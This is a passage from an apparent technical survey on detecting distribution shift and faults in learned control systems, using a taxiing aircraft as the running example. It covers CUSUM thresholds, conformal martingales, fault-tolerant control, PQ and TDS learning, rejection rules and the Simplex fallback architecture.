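| Alarm level $h$ | Mean time between false alarms | Mean detection delay |
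|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 minutes | 3.7 samples (0.18 s) |
| 4 | 13 minutes | 4.7 samples (0.23 s) |
| 5 | 95 minutes | 5.7 samples (0.28 s) |
| 6 | 12 hours | 6.7 samples (0.33 s) |
| 7 | 3.6 days | 7.7 samples (0.38 s) |

Raising the CUSUM threshold $h$ by one unit adds one sample to the detection delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by about 7.4. A test on single samples would need a threshold of 4.3 standard deviations to match the CUSUM rule's 95 minutes between false alarms. It would then flag only 1.1% of faulty samples, for an average delay of 4.6 seconds. The aircraft would roll 46 m before the alarm, compared with 3 m under the CUSUM rule.

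These figures are accurate enough for choosing a first setting. An approximation by the statistician Hawkins is typically within 3%.

A false alarm can come well before the mean time of 95 minutes. On a ten-minute taxi, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with $h = 5$ and about 0.2% with $h = 7$.

Detecting small shifts quickly requires a smaller $k$. At a command of 0.2, the half-strength actuator shifts the residual by only 0.4 standard deviations, so with $k = 1$ the sum still tends to fall, and detection takes about two minutes on average. Setting $k = 0.2$ and $h = 21.6$ keeps the time between false alarms at 95 minutes and detects this shift in about 5 seconds, but the larger shift then takes 12 or 13 samples to detect instead of 6. Engineers can run both rules side by side, though this roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

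Errors in the model also accumulate. If the true steering gain is 10% below the model's, a command of 1 shifts a healthy aircraft's residual by 0.4 standard deviations, and the time between false alarms falls from 95 minutes to about two.

A CUSUM detector will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas a martingale with an alarm level of 100 probably never will. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas note that no detector can have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a chance below 1 of ever raising one. They recommend limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm when one would have extremely serious consequences, and setting a minimum average time to a false alarm when operators can tolerate occasional ones.

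They also construct a conformal version of CUSUM that doesn't require engineers to know the distribution before or after the change. For this version, the delay approaches

$$\frac{\ln(\text{mean time between false alarms, in samples})}{D}$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence in one faulty sample. For a shift of two standard deviations in Gaussian noise, $D = 2$. With 113,000 samples between false alarms, the formula gives 5.8 samples, almost the same as Siegmund's 5.7. The result is asymptotic, however, and assumes independent samples.

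### Learned scores in a driving simulator

Researchers at Vanderbilt University were early to combine these tools with neural networks in a control loop. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. A network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller braked. The network's 8,160 training images had rain levels from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. In some test runs, the rain gradually rose above 20, which changed only the images and did not affect tyre grip.

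Their first detector worked in four steps:

1. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which can reconstruct one image in several slightly different ways, made 5, 10 or 20 reconstructions of each camera image.
2. The detector turned each reconstruction error into a p-value by ranking it among the errors on 2,040 held-out images.
3. A martingale averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$ combined the p-values for that image.
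4. A CUSUM rule added up the logarithm of the martingale over successive images.

The second detector used a neural-network version of support vector data description (SVDD), which scores an image by how far its features are from the centre of the normal ones. It applied the martingale to the p-values of the most recent images and compared the result with a plain threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos's extended study, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022), added versions with saliency maps, which give more weight to the pixels that most affect the distance estimate. The table gives the range over six settings of each detector, at 20 images a second.

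| Detector | False alarms (108 normal runs) | Missed (92 rainy runs) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0–2 | 0 | 18–20 images (0.9–1.0 s) |
| VAE with saliency map | 0–1 | 0 | 21–24 images (1.1–1.2 s) |
| SVDD | 0–2 | 0 | 12–18 images (0.6–0.9 s) |
| SVDD with saliency map | 0–2 | 0 | 13–18 images (0.7–0.9 s) |

The saliency maps delayed the alarms because slightly too much rain barely affected the distance estimate. Cai and Koutsoukos consider this an advantage.

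Cai and Koutsoukos's excellent results may not hold on new runs, because they searched for thresholds that gave short delays and few false alarms and describe no separate set of runs for the search. The 108 normal runs lasted about seven seconds each, less than 13 minutes in total, so a setting that raised no false alarms in them could still average up to about 14 an hour. The VAE with 20 reconstructions took about 65 milliseconds per image, too long when a new image arrived every 50, while SVDD took less than 3.

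In another simulation, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. On recordings from a real car, they raised no false alarms in 50 normal runs and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones, with delays of about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. But the two sets of recordings differed greatly, since the normal runs came from cloudy motorways and the unfamiliar ones from sunny residential streets.

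The 2020 paper treated the p-values as independent and uniformly distributed, but the 2022 version states that they aren't. The alarm thresholds therefore came from experiments, without a guarantee from Ville's inequality. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), from the same group, bases the score on both the image and the network's prediction, so the detector can also respond to some changes in the relation between them.

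### How correlated samples break the guarantees

Successive camera images are nearly identical, and shuffling them would noticeably change the video, so they aren't exchangeable. One harmless glare on the lens can produce dozens of small p-values in a row, each of which raises the martingale as if it were new evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos warned that a martingale on such a sequence would keep growing even on normal images.

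CUSUM has the same weakness. Suppose each gust lasts four samples, so that the same noise value appears in four successive residuals. The false-alarm rate of a test on single samples doesn't change. But CUSUM counts each gust four times, and with $k = 1$ and $h = 5$ the mean time between false alarms drops from 95 minutes to about 12 seconds.

Cai and Koutsoukos tried to account for the correlation between successive scores when choosing the window length. In the braking simulation, the correlation fell below 0.1 for images more than nine steps apart, so they used windows of ten or more. This doesn't solve the problem, because each window still contains consecutive images, whose scores are correlated.

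Reusing the same held-out set creates a subtler dependence, even when the samples are independent. With nine held-out scores, a normal sample has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring above all of them. If it does, the held-out scores were probably low, and the chance for the next normal sample rises to 2 in 11. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) corrects for this exactly by calculating the probability of each possible rank from the ranks so far.

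### Blocks, whole runs and predictions

Blocking is a simple way to handle correlated samples, and it treats a group of neighbouring samples as one. If each gust lasts four samples, engineers can feed the CUSUM rule one residual from each group of four. With $h$ lowered to 4.3, the mean time between false alarms returns to 95 minutes, but the delay rises from 0.3 seconds to one second.

For robots that repeat a task, the block can be a whole run. Engineers record the highest score in each normal run and set the threshold from those maxima. Samples within a run can be correlated to any degree, provided that the runs are exchangeable. With 19 runs, a threshold at the highest maximum limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 999 runs.

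*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses whole-run calibration for the action-consistency check described earlier. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a threshold that varies during a run, again with a limit on false alarms per successful run. The limit may not hold on a new task, because engineers have no runs of that task to calibrate with.

Another repair is to test predictions instead of raw observations. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) considers exchangeability generally unsuitable for sequences in which each observation depends on earlier ones. Its monitors bet against a model's predictions of the next step. A Kalman filter's residuals are similarly useful because a correct model already accounts for the dependence between successive readings. If the model omits long gusts, though, the residuals will still be correlated.

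### Changing conditions and slow faults

Normal conditions also change over time. If the held-out images come from the morning, long evening shadows may lower the p-values of good images.

Weighting can help when engineers know what has changed. Each held-out score gets a weight $w_i$ that reflects how much more common its conditions are now, and the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{w + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge s]}{w + \sum_i w_i}$$

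where $w$ is the weight of the new sample and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out samples come from calm days and 100 from windy ones, and the aircraft moves to an airfield where half the days are windy. The weights are 0.56 for calm samples and 5 for windy ones. The weighted set is then about as informative as 360 equally weighted samples. Weighting can't help with conditions that are missing from the held-out set, such as snow.

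Adaptive conformal methods don't need to know what has changed. A simple version raises the threshold $q$ after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each sample without one:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(a_t - \alpha)$$

where $a_t$ is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\gamma$ is the step size. Over a long run, the share of samples flagged approaches $\alpha$ whatever the data. That includes data from an aircraft with a broken actuator, so the rule would eventually treat the fault as normal. The monitor by Lin and colleagues has a better signal to adapt to, namely the errors in its own earlier predictions.

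Subtracting a running average of the residual hides slow faults more than sudden ones. Suppose the actuator loses half its strength over an hour under a steady command of 1, and the running average has a memory of one minute. The average follows the fault so closely that the adjusted residual shifts by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the CUSUM rule can hardly distinguish from noise. Without the running average, the rule would typically raise an alarm after about ten minutes, when the actuator had lost less than a tenth of its strength. A sudden failure would trigger an alarm either way, because the running average needs much longer than 0.3 seconds to adjust.

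Standard conformal martingales can absorb faults in a similar way, because they rank each new score among all the scores so far. A typical score from the half-strength actuator has a p-value of about 0.02 when ranked against 1,000 normal scores, but about 0.26 after 1,000 faulty scores have been added.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by ranking against a fixed reference set. Their betting rule, taken from earlier work, penalizes each bet because a finite reference set describes normal scores imperfectly. With 1,000 reference scores, 95% confidence and the simplest version of the penalty, the gambler can't profit from shifts smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations.

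With a fixed reference, harmless changes such as evening shadows may also set off alarms. Engineers can let the camera detector adapt to the time of day while keeping the actuator's reference fixed until a mechanic confirms that the actuator is healthy.

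## Dividing the work between robust training and detection

Evening shadows cause false alarms only if the detector's record of normal images lacks them. The aircraft's builders could train the controller on evening images and add those images to the record. For each condition they can anticipate, they can either train the controller to tolerate it or rely on a detector and a fallback controller to handle it.

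As the set widens, a single robust solution "may be extremely conservative" and therefore perform poorly, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report recommends research on methods that combine robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by mixing several models or switching between them. But a system that switches must detect when to do so, and both false alarms and missed faults hurt its performance.

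### Passive and active fault-tolerant control

For faults, this is the choice between passive and active fault tolerance. Passive fault tolerance uses a fixed controller whose designer considered the faults in advance, as Jiang (2003) describes it in *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis*, while active fault tolerance changes the controller after a diagnosis.

Suppose the taxiing controller corrects a fraction $g$ of the measured distance from the centreline at each step, while a side wind pushes the aircraft 5 cm per step. The aircraft settles where the two balance, $5/g$ cm from the centreline, which is 25 cm when $g = 0.2$. If the actuator loses half its strength, $g$ falls to 0.1 and the distance doubles to 50 cm.

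A passive design might use $g = 0.4$, so that the aircraft stays within 25 cm even with the weak actuator. But a larger $g$ also makes the aircraft follow errors in the camera's position estimate more closely. If these errors are independent from step to step, the aircraft wanders by $\sqrt{g/(2-g)}$ times their standard deviation, which is 0.33 for $g = 0.2$ and 0.50 for $g = 0.4$. The passive design therefore makes the healthy aircraft wander 50% more in calm air, even if the actuator never weakens.

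An active design keeps $g = 0.2$ and doubles the commands once it has diagnosed a half-strength actuator. But if it misdiagnosed a healthy actuator as having lost 90% of its strength, it would multiply the commands by ten, raising $g$ to 2. Each correction would then overshoot the centreline by as much as the original error, and the aircraft would never settle.

*Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), which concerns spacecraft, makes both points in general terms: passive controllers are more conservative, and active ones depend heavily on the diagnosis. An active system needs more than an alarm. *Fault Detection and Identification* (2016) describes changing the controller during operation as the main difficulty, because it requires detailed information about how the plant has changed. Some designs combine passive and active control. For the aircraft, a sensible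 combination would tolerate small losses of strength passively and diagnose large ones.

### What each division of work costs

The best division depends on how often each condition occurs and how much it costs. Here is an invented case with three conditions, where costs are in arbitrary units per hour:

| | Calm | Storm | Actuator fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operating time | 94% | 5% | 1% |
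| Nominal controller | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust controller | 1.6 | 4 | 100 |
| Fallback controller | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The detector raises false alarms 2% of the time in calm conditions and catches 90% of actuator faults. When it works with the nominal controller, it also flags 80% of storms. With the robust controller it flags none, since that controller can handle them. The average cost of the nominal controller with the detector is

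$$0.94\,(0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 5) + 0.05\,(0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 100) + 0.01\,(0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100) = 2.36.$$

The table compares all four combinations, then repeats the comparison for storms that cost the nominal controller only 20.

| | Storm costs 100: alone | Storm costs 100: with detector | Storm costs 20: alone | Storm costs 20: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | 6.94 | 2.36 | 2.94 | 1.56 |
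| Robust controller | 2.70 | 1.91 | 2.70 | 1.91 |

With severe storms, the robust controller with a detector has the lowest average cost. Compared with the nominal controller with a detector, it adds about 0.55 to the average cost in calm weather but reduces it by 1.00 in storms. With milder storms the reduction is only 0.20, so the nominal controller with a detector does better. The two have equal average costs when the nominal controller's cost per storm is about 55.

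Even with storms at 100, the nominal controller would also be the better choice if storms took up less than about 2.8% of the time, or if the detector flagged more than about 89% of them.

Neither controller can handle the actuator fault, so the detector is worth having in every case. For the robust controller, it reduces the loss from faults by 0.86 and adds a loss of 0.06 from false alarms. On these figures, it would still be worth having at a false-alarm rate of 26%, although operators would probably switch it off at a much lower rate.

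The min-max rule ranks the two controllers equally when each is used alone, because the fault gives both a worst cost of 100. A softer version of robust learning, listed in Liu and colleagues' survey of distribution shift, uses conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of the time. Over the worst 10%, the nominal controller averages 60.4 and the robust one 12.6. Designers can adjust that fraction instead of guarding only against the single worst condition.

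The least realistic assumption is that the fallback costs 5 even when the actuator has failed. The fallback would then need another way to steer or stop the aircraft, such as the brakes.

### How robustness hides evidence

The example also assumes that the detector catches 90% of actuator faults with either controller. If the robust controller masked faults so well that the detector caught fewer than about 43% of them, it would lose its advantage over the nominal controller even with severe storms.

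As noted earlier, feedback can conceal a weakening actuator by steering harder. The table shows how far this can go if a steady side wind normally requires 20% of full steering and the controller always steers until the aircraft is back on the centreline:

| Strength lost | Command, as a share of full steering | Distance from centreline | Missing force, as a share of full steering |
|---|---|---|---|
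| 0% | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 80% |
| More than 80% | 100% | Keeps growing | More than 80% |

A detector that compares commands with motion gets more evidence as the fault grows, because the larger commands make the missing force larger too.

Robust training can hide evidence in a similar way. Suppose one of the network's features responds to rain, with an average of 0 in clear weather, 2 in drizzle and 5 in heavy rain, and a standard deviation of 1 in each. If a detector's threshold on this feature is set to flag 1% of drizzle images, it catches 75% of heavy-rain images. The builders then train the network to handle drizzle, and the averages shrink to 0, 0.2 and 0.5 while the standard deviation stays at 1. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of drizzle images, the detector catches only 2% of heavy-rain images.

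Training on drizzle doesn't guarantee accurate position estimates in heavy rain, and the runway will be slippery in any case.

### Keeping faults visible

For the camera, the simplest remedy is to give the detector separate features, such as those of a pretrained network that was not trained to ignore rain. The builders should still calibrate the detector on every condition the controller handles. In the example, a threshold set on clear images alone would catch 99.6% of images in heavy rain but also flag 37% of drizzly ones. Adding drizzle to the calibration set removes nearly all of those false alarms but lowers detection of heavy rain to 75%.

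For actuator faults, engineers can design the controller and the detector together. Most diagnosis methods began as separate monitoring tools, and *Reconfigurable Controller Design For Actuator Faults In A Four-Tank System Benchmark* (2012) notes that some therefore don't meet the needs of a controller that has to adjust itself. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), on small power sources connected to the grid, instead requires diagnosis to work equally well with any type of controller.

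That requirement is realistic for some faults. With an exact linear model, the residual already accounts for the commands, so a constant sensor error shifts it by the same amount under any controller. A weakened actuator, however, shifts it in proportion to the command, so the designer should check how quickly the detector responds with each candidate controller. In the example above, an alarm that goes off when the command reaches twice its usual value for the current wind would leave the aircraft 60% of full steering in reserve.

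A test signal helps when the controller steers too little to reveal a weak actuator. Suppose the system adds small commands of +0.2 and −0.2 in a random order for five seconds, or 100 samples. In the yaw-rate model used earlier, a half-strength actuator then shifts each residual by only 0.4 standard deviations. If the detector reverses the sign of the residual whenever the test command is negative and then averages all 100, the average shifts by four of its own standard deviations. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches the fault about 92% of the time. Gusts mostly cancel because they don't follow the random order, and the test commands move the nose less than ordinary bumps do.

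### Chow's rule for declining to answer

Once a detector has produced its evidence, the system still has to decide whether to act on it. For classifiers, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, trace the study of this decision to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. If a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and declining costs $c$, Chow's rule is to answer only when

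$$\max_k\ p(k \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the correct label is $k$. With $c = 0.1$, the classifier should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. With two classes and $c$ above 0.5 it should always answer, since a guess costs less on average than declining.

The same reasoning applies to the fallback controller. In the cost example, the robust controller should hand over when continuing would cost more than 5 on average. If the only possible conditions are calm weather and an actuator fault with probability $p$, this means

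$$1.6\,(1-p) + 100\,p > 5,$$

or $p$ above about 3.5%. An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 32%, so the system should hand over even though about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

Chow's rule minimises the average loss only if the probabilities it uses are correct. They often aren't for unfamiliar inputs, so guarantees under distribution shift need a different approach.

### PQ learning

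Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, named after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it is willing to answer. With high probability, these must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] \;+\; \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

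where $f$ gives the correct labels. The first term is the share of training-like inputs that the learner rejects, and the second is the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong.

The definition limits rejections on $P$ because no learner can guarantee few rejections on an arbitrary $Q$. If every test image shows snow, rejecting them all may be the right decision. The rejection rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If 95% of test images come from $P$ and the rest show snow, that distance is 5%, so the learner rejects at most $\varepsilon + 5\%$ of the test images.

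Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples, and start with $S$ containing every input.
2. Look for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training inputs in $S$ but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs in $S$.
3. Remove from $S$ every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier exists.

Suppose an airport wants to predict ice from temperature alone, using a single cut-off. Its records show ice on every day below −4 °C, none above 3 °C, and no days in between, so any cut-off in that gap fits them equally well. If many new days fall in the gap, Rejectron finds cut-offs that give different predictions for those days and makes no prediction for them. If none do, the cut-offs all give the same predictions, so Rejectron makes a prediction for every day.

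The unlabelled test inputs are essential because a classifier with a tiny error rate on $P$ may still be wrong about one rare kind of input, and $Q$ may consist almost entirely of that kind. Each such input can look normal on its own, but a large cluster of them is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of handwritten lower-case and capital letters. A version of the algorithm that doesn't use labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

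The guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ measures the complexity of the class of classifiers. Halving the error bound therefore takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate.

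PQ learning covers only covariate shift, which is a bigger problem for the aircraft. It could handle snowy images, but not a weakened actuator that makes the learned motion model wrong. Rejectron also needs a batch of test inputs, so it suits a nightly review of the day's images better than a decision within 50 milliseconds.

Rejection isn't always the right response to a narrow training set. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

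### Testing a whole batch for shift

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) makes one decision for the whole test distribution. In the definition by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner either rejects or returns a classifier, and two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the test distribution.
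- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

At an airfield with occasional snow, a PQ learner could reject just the snowy images, whereas a TDS learner might reject the airfield's data entirely. A TDS learner may also reject data after a harmless shift, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical.

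One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of the input variables. The learner computes all moments up to degree $k$ and rejects the test data if any moment differs too much between the training and test data. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works for classes such as decision trees when the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, but the number of moments grows quickly. With 100 input variables and $k = 4$, there are about 4.6 million.

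For a flat boundary through the origin, the test is more direct. The training data determine the boundary to within a small margin of error, and the learner checks that few test inputs fall inside that margin.

Certifying a classifier on shifted data can be much harder than learning it. For convex sets with Gaussian training data, known algorithms learn in time that grows roughly as $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the number of input variables, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in $d$.

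*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in running time, when nothing is known about the training distribution. This holds even though PQ learning looks more demanding because it judges inputs one by one. If a TDS learner rejects a batch, it must have found a difference between the training and test data. The paper's construction amplifies this difference and uses it to divide the inputs into regions. It then rejects the regions that contain mostly test data and trains a separate classifier wherever the TDS learner accepts.

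The result suggests that efficient algorithms are unlikely to exist, since researchers already had strong evidence that PQ learning is intractable even for flat boundaries. One way around this is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees any test data. An engineer with a good simulator could sometimes supply these labels.

Another way is to assume a simple training distribution, as Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) do in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They reduce the running time for several classes of classifiers from exponential to polynomial in the number of inputs. Imperfect labels weaken their error bound. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1% of both training and test data. The bound on accepted errors is then about 21% if the learner may reject 10% of training-like inputs, and about 11%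 if it may reject 20%.

The taxiing network estimates a distance, so its task is regression, not classification. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to regression with simple neural networks, including those with one hidden layer. These results are still far from covering networks that process camera images.

### When detection is as hard as robustness

Declining to answer seems easier than answering correctly. For small changes to an input, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that it isn't much easier. Suppose a detector accepts a normal input and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always answers and is correct for every change within $\epsilon/2$:

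1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search within $\epsilon/2$ for any input that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because the original input is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, so its label must be correct.

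Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector at $\epsilon$. The option to reject therefore exactly doubles the distance a system can handle.

Tramèr used this result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for small photographs supposedly achieved 75% accuracy within a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy within 1.45. The best existing classifier achieved 30% within that distance. Detectors generally perform worse against attackers who know how they work.

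The search in step 2 of the reduction is usually far too slow to run on a neural network, so a detector can still be the only practical option. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power, and the reduction needs no extra data. The proof also assumes that the altered input stays close to the original under some measure of distance. Snow and broken actuators don't fit that assumption, so the result doesn't imply that detecting snow is as hard as steering through it.

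### Training robustness and rejection together

Engineers can train one network to do both prediction and detection, instead of adding a detector to a finished network. *Learning to Verify* (2026) mentions earlier models with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the decision to reject. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested how well adversarially trained classifiers detect their own errors, then designed a training method to improve this.

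Their method, EV-AT, makes the network output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j (e_j + 1)}$$

With no evidence, each of three classes has a probability of one third. Evidence of 8 for one class and none for the others raises that class's probability to 82%. The network rejects an image if the probabilities are too evenly spread. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises any difference in evidence between an image and a slightly altered copy.

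Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network and training budget. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that a classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible rejection rates. It combines the error rate $e$ with the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

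The table shows results for networks trained with basic data augmentation and tested on images with worst-case pixel changes of up to about 3% of the brightness range. The last column is calculated from the other two using this formula.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC (lower is better) | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.94 |
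| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training, but its certainty is a less reliable sign of which answers are wrong. The chance that a random wrong answer is rated more certain than a random right one rises from about 2.5% to 6.8%. Sournac and colleagues call confident errors of this kind silent failures, because they pass the rejection test. EV-AT keeps most of the gain in accuracy and lowers that chance to about 3%, which is close to standard adversarial training but not better.

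Averaged over normal and altered images and four kinds of data augmentation, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.5%, compared with 70.3% and 7.7% for the best earlier method. Both parts of the training matter, because accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1% in one set of tests without the penalty for differences in evidence, and replacing the evidence loss with an ordinary classification loss raised the AUGRC from 6.7% to 7.9%.

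The earlier methods still had to reject most of the altered images to keep errors to 5% of those they accepted. TRADES-AWP accepted only 26% of the altered images, and IKL-AT 23%. The tests also included blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, on which EV-AT again did best. But every photograph showed an object from a class used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would reject an object from an unfamiliar class.

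## Responding to an alarm

When the network produces no output, the taxiing aircraft is still rolling at 10 m/s and needs its next steering command within 50 milliseconds. The builders have to decide in advance what the system will do in that case. Hodge and colleagues treat this planning as part of deploying any learned component. The plan should define the immediate action for each alert, a way to assess its impact and the steps to correct the problem.

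### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | Example on the runway | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Save the images and residuals | Someone who reads the log |
| Slow down | Taxi at 5 m/s | Working brakes and a task that can wait |
| Gather information | Take more images or add small test commands | Time and room to move |
| Discard one sensor | Ignore gyroscope 1 | Another source of the same measurement, and knowledge of which sensor failed |
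| Reconfigure the controller | Double the commands to a half-strength actuator | An accurate estimate of the fault |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Steer by satellite position instead of the camera | Sensors and actuators that still work, and a state from which the fallback can recover |
| Stop | Brake to a standstill | Brakes, distance and a safe place to stand |
| Call a human | Ask a pilot to steer | Time, attention and the right information |

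The order is only approximate. Stopping is a mild response on an empty taxiway, but it is dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight.

False alarms do less harm when the response is mild, so mild responses can have lower thresholds. With the CUSUM rule described earlier, the aircraft could log an event at an alarm level of 3, slow down at 5 and stop at 7. It would make a needless log entry about every 1.7 minutes, but a needless stop only every 3.6 days. If the actuator lost half its strength, the stop would come 0.2 seconds after the log entry.

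### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for handing over control is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller, which does the job well but which nobody has verified. On the aircraft, this is the learned controller.
- A simple controller, which does less but which engineers can verify. Here it just applies the brakes.
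- A switch, which hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the plant safe.

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe. Before each command $u_t$ from the advanced controller, the switch checks that

$$\text{Reach}(x_t, u_t) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

where $\text{Reach}(x_t, u_t)$ contains every state that the plant could be in one step later, given the command and any disturbance within the stated limits. If the check succeeds, the plant carries out the command. If it fails, the simple controller takes over from the current state, which is still in $\mathcal{R}$ because the previous check succeeded. The advanced controller can therefore make any mistake at all without causing an accident, as long as the plant model and the limits are right.

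The switch has to act before anything goes wrong. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that many older enforcement methods change a system's behaviour only when it is about to break a rule, which may be too late for a learned controller. They also describe shields, which replace or block individual unsafe commands instead of handing over control completely. Engineers can compute a shield that blocks nothing unnecessarily for a plant with finitely many states, but this is impossible in general for continuous plants, so they settle for a smaller safe set and more interventions.

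Computing time matters too. One method that Könighofer and colleagues describe uses the time between decisions to analyse the possible commands, but there is no upper limit on how long the analysis can take. The method suits a system that can safely wait for the answer, which a moving aircraft cannot do.

A reachability check also depends on its model of the plant. If the brakes have lost half their strength, the switch will approve states from which the aircraft can no longer stop. An anomaly detector that compares braking commands with actual deceleration could reveal the loss of braking strength. The detector therefore complements the reachability check, which covers bad commands but not changes that make the check itself invalid.

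### The time budget on the runway

Suppose the aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, with 3 m of runway left at its side. At 10 m/s, it drifts sideways at $10 \sin 5° = 0.87$ m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² takes $10^2/(2 \times 3) = 16.7$ m, during which it drifts another 1.45 m. That leaves 1.55 m, or about 1.8 seconds, for detecting the problem and switching. In general,

$$t = \frac{m}{v \sin\theta} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

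where $m$ is the side margin, $v$ the speed, $\theta$ the heading error and $a$ the deceleration.

The CUSUM rule takes an average of 0.3 seconds to detect the half-strength actuator. If the next command takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds (an invented figure) to reach full force, there are about 1.1 seconds to spare. But a camera detector that collects images for 2 seconds before deciding is too slow, because the aircraft would stop 0.2 m beyond the edge even if the brakes reached full force instantly.

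The budget is very sensitive to conditions:

| Situation | Time for detection and switching |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 s |
| Speed of 5 m/s | 6.1 s |
| Aircraft keeps turning away by 1 degree per second | 1.0 s |
| Position uncertain by 0.5 m and heading by 2 degrees | 0.4 s |
| Snow halves the braking force | 0.1 s |
| Heading error of 10 degrees | 0.06 s |

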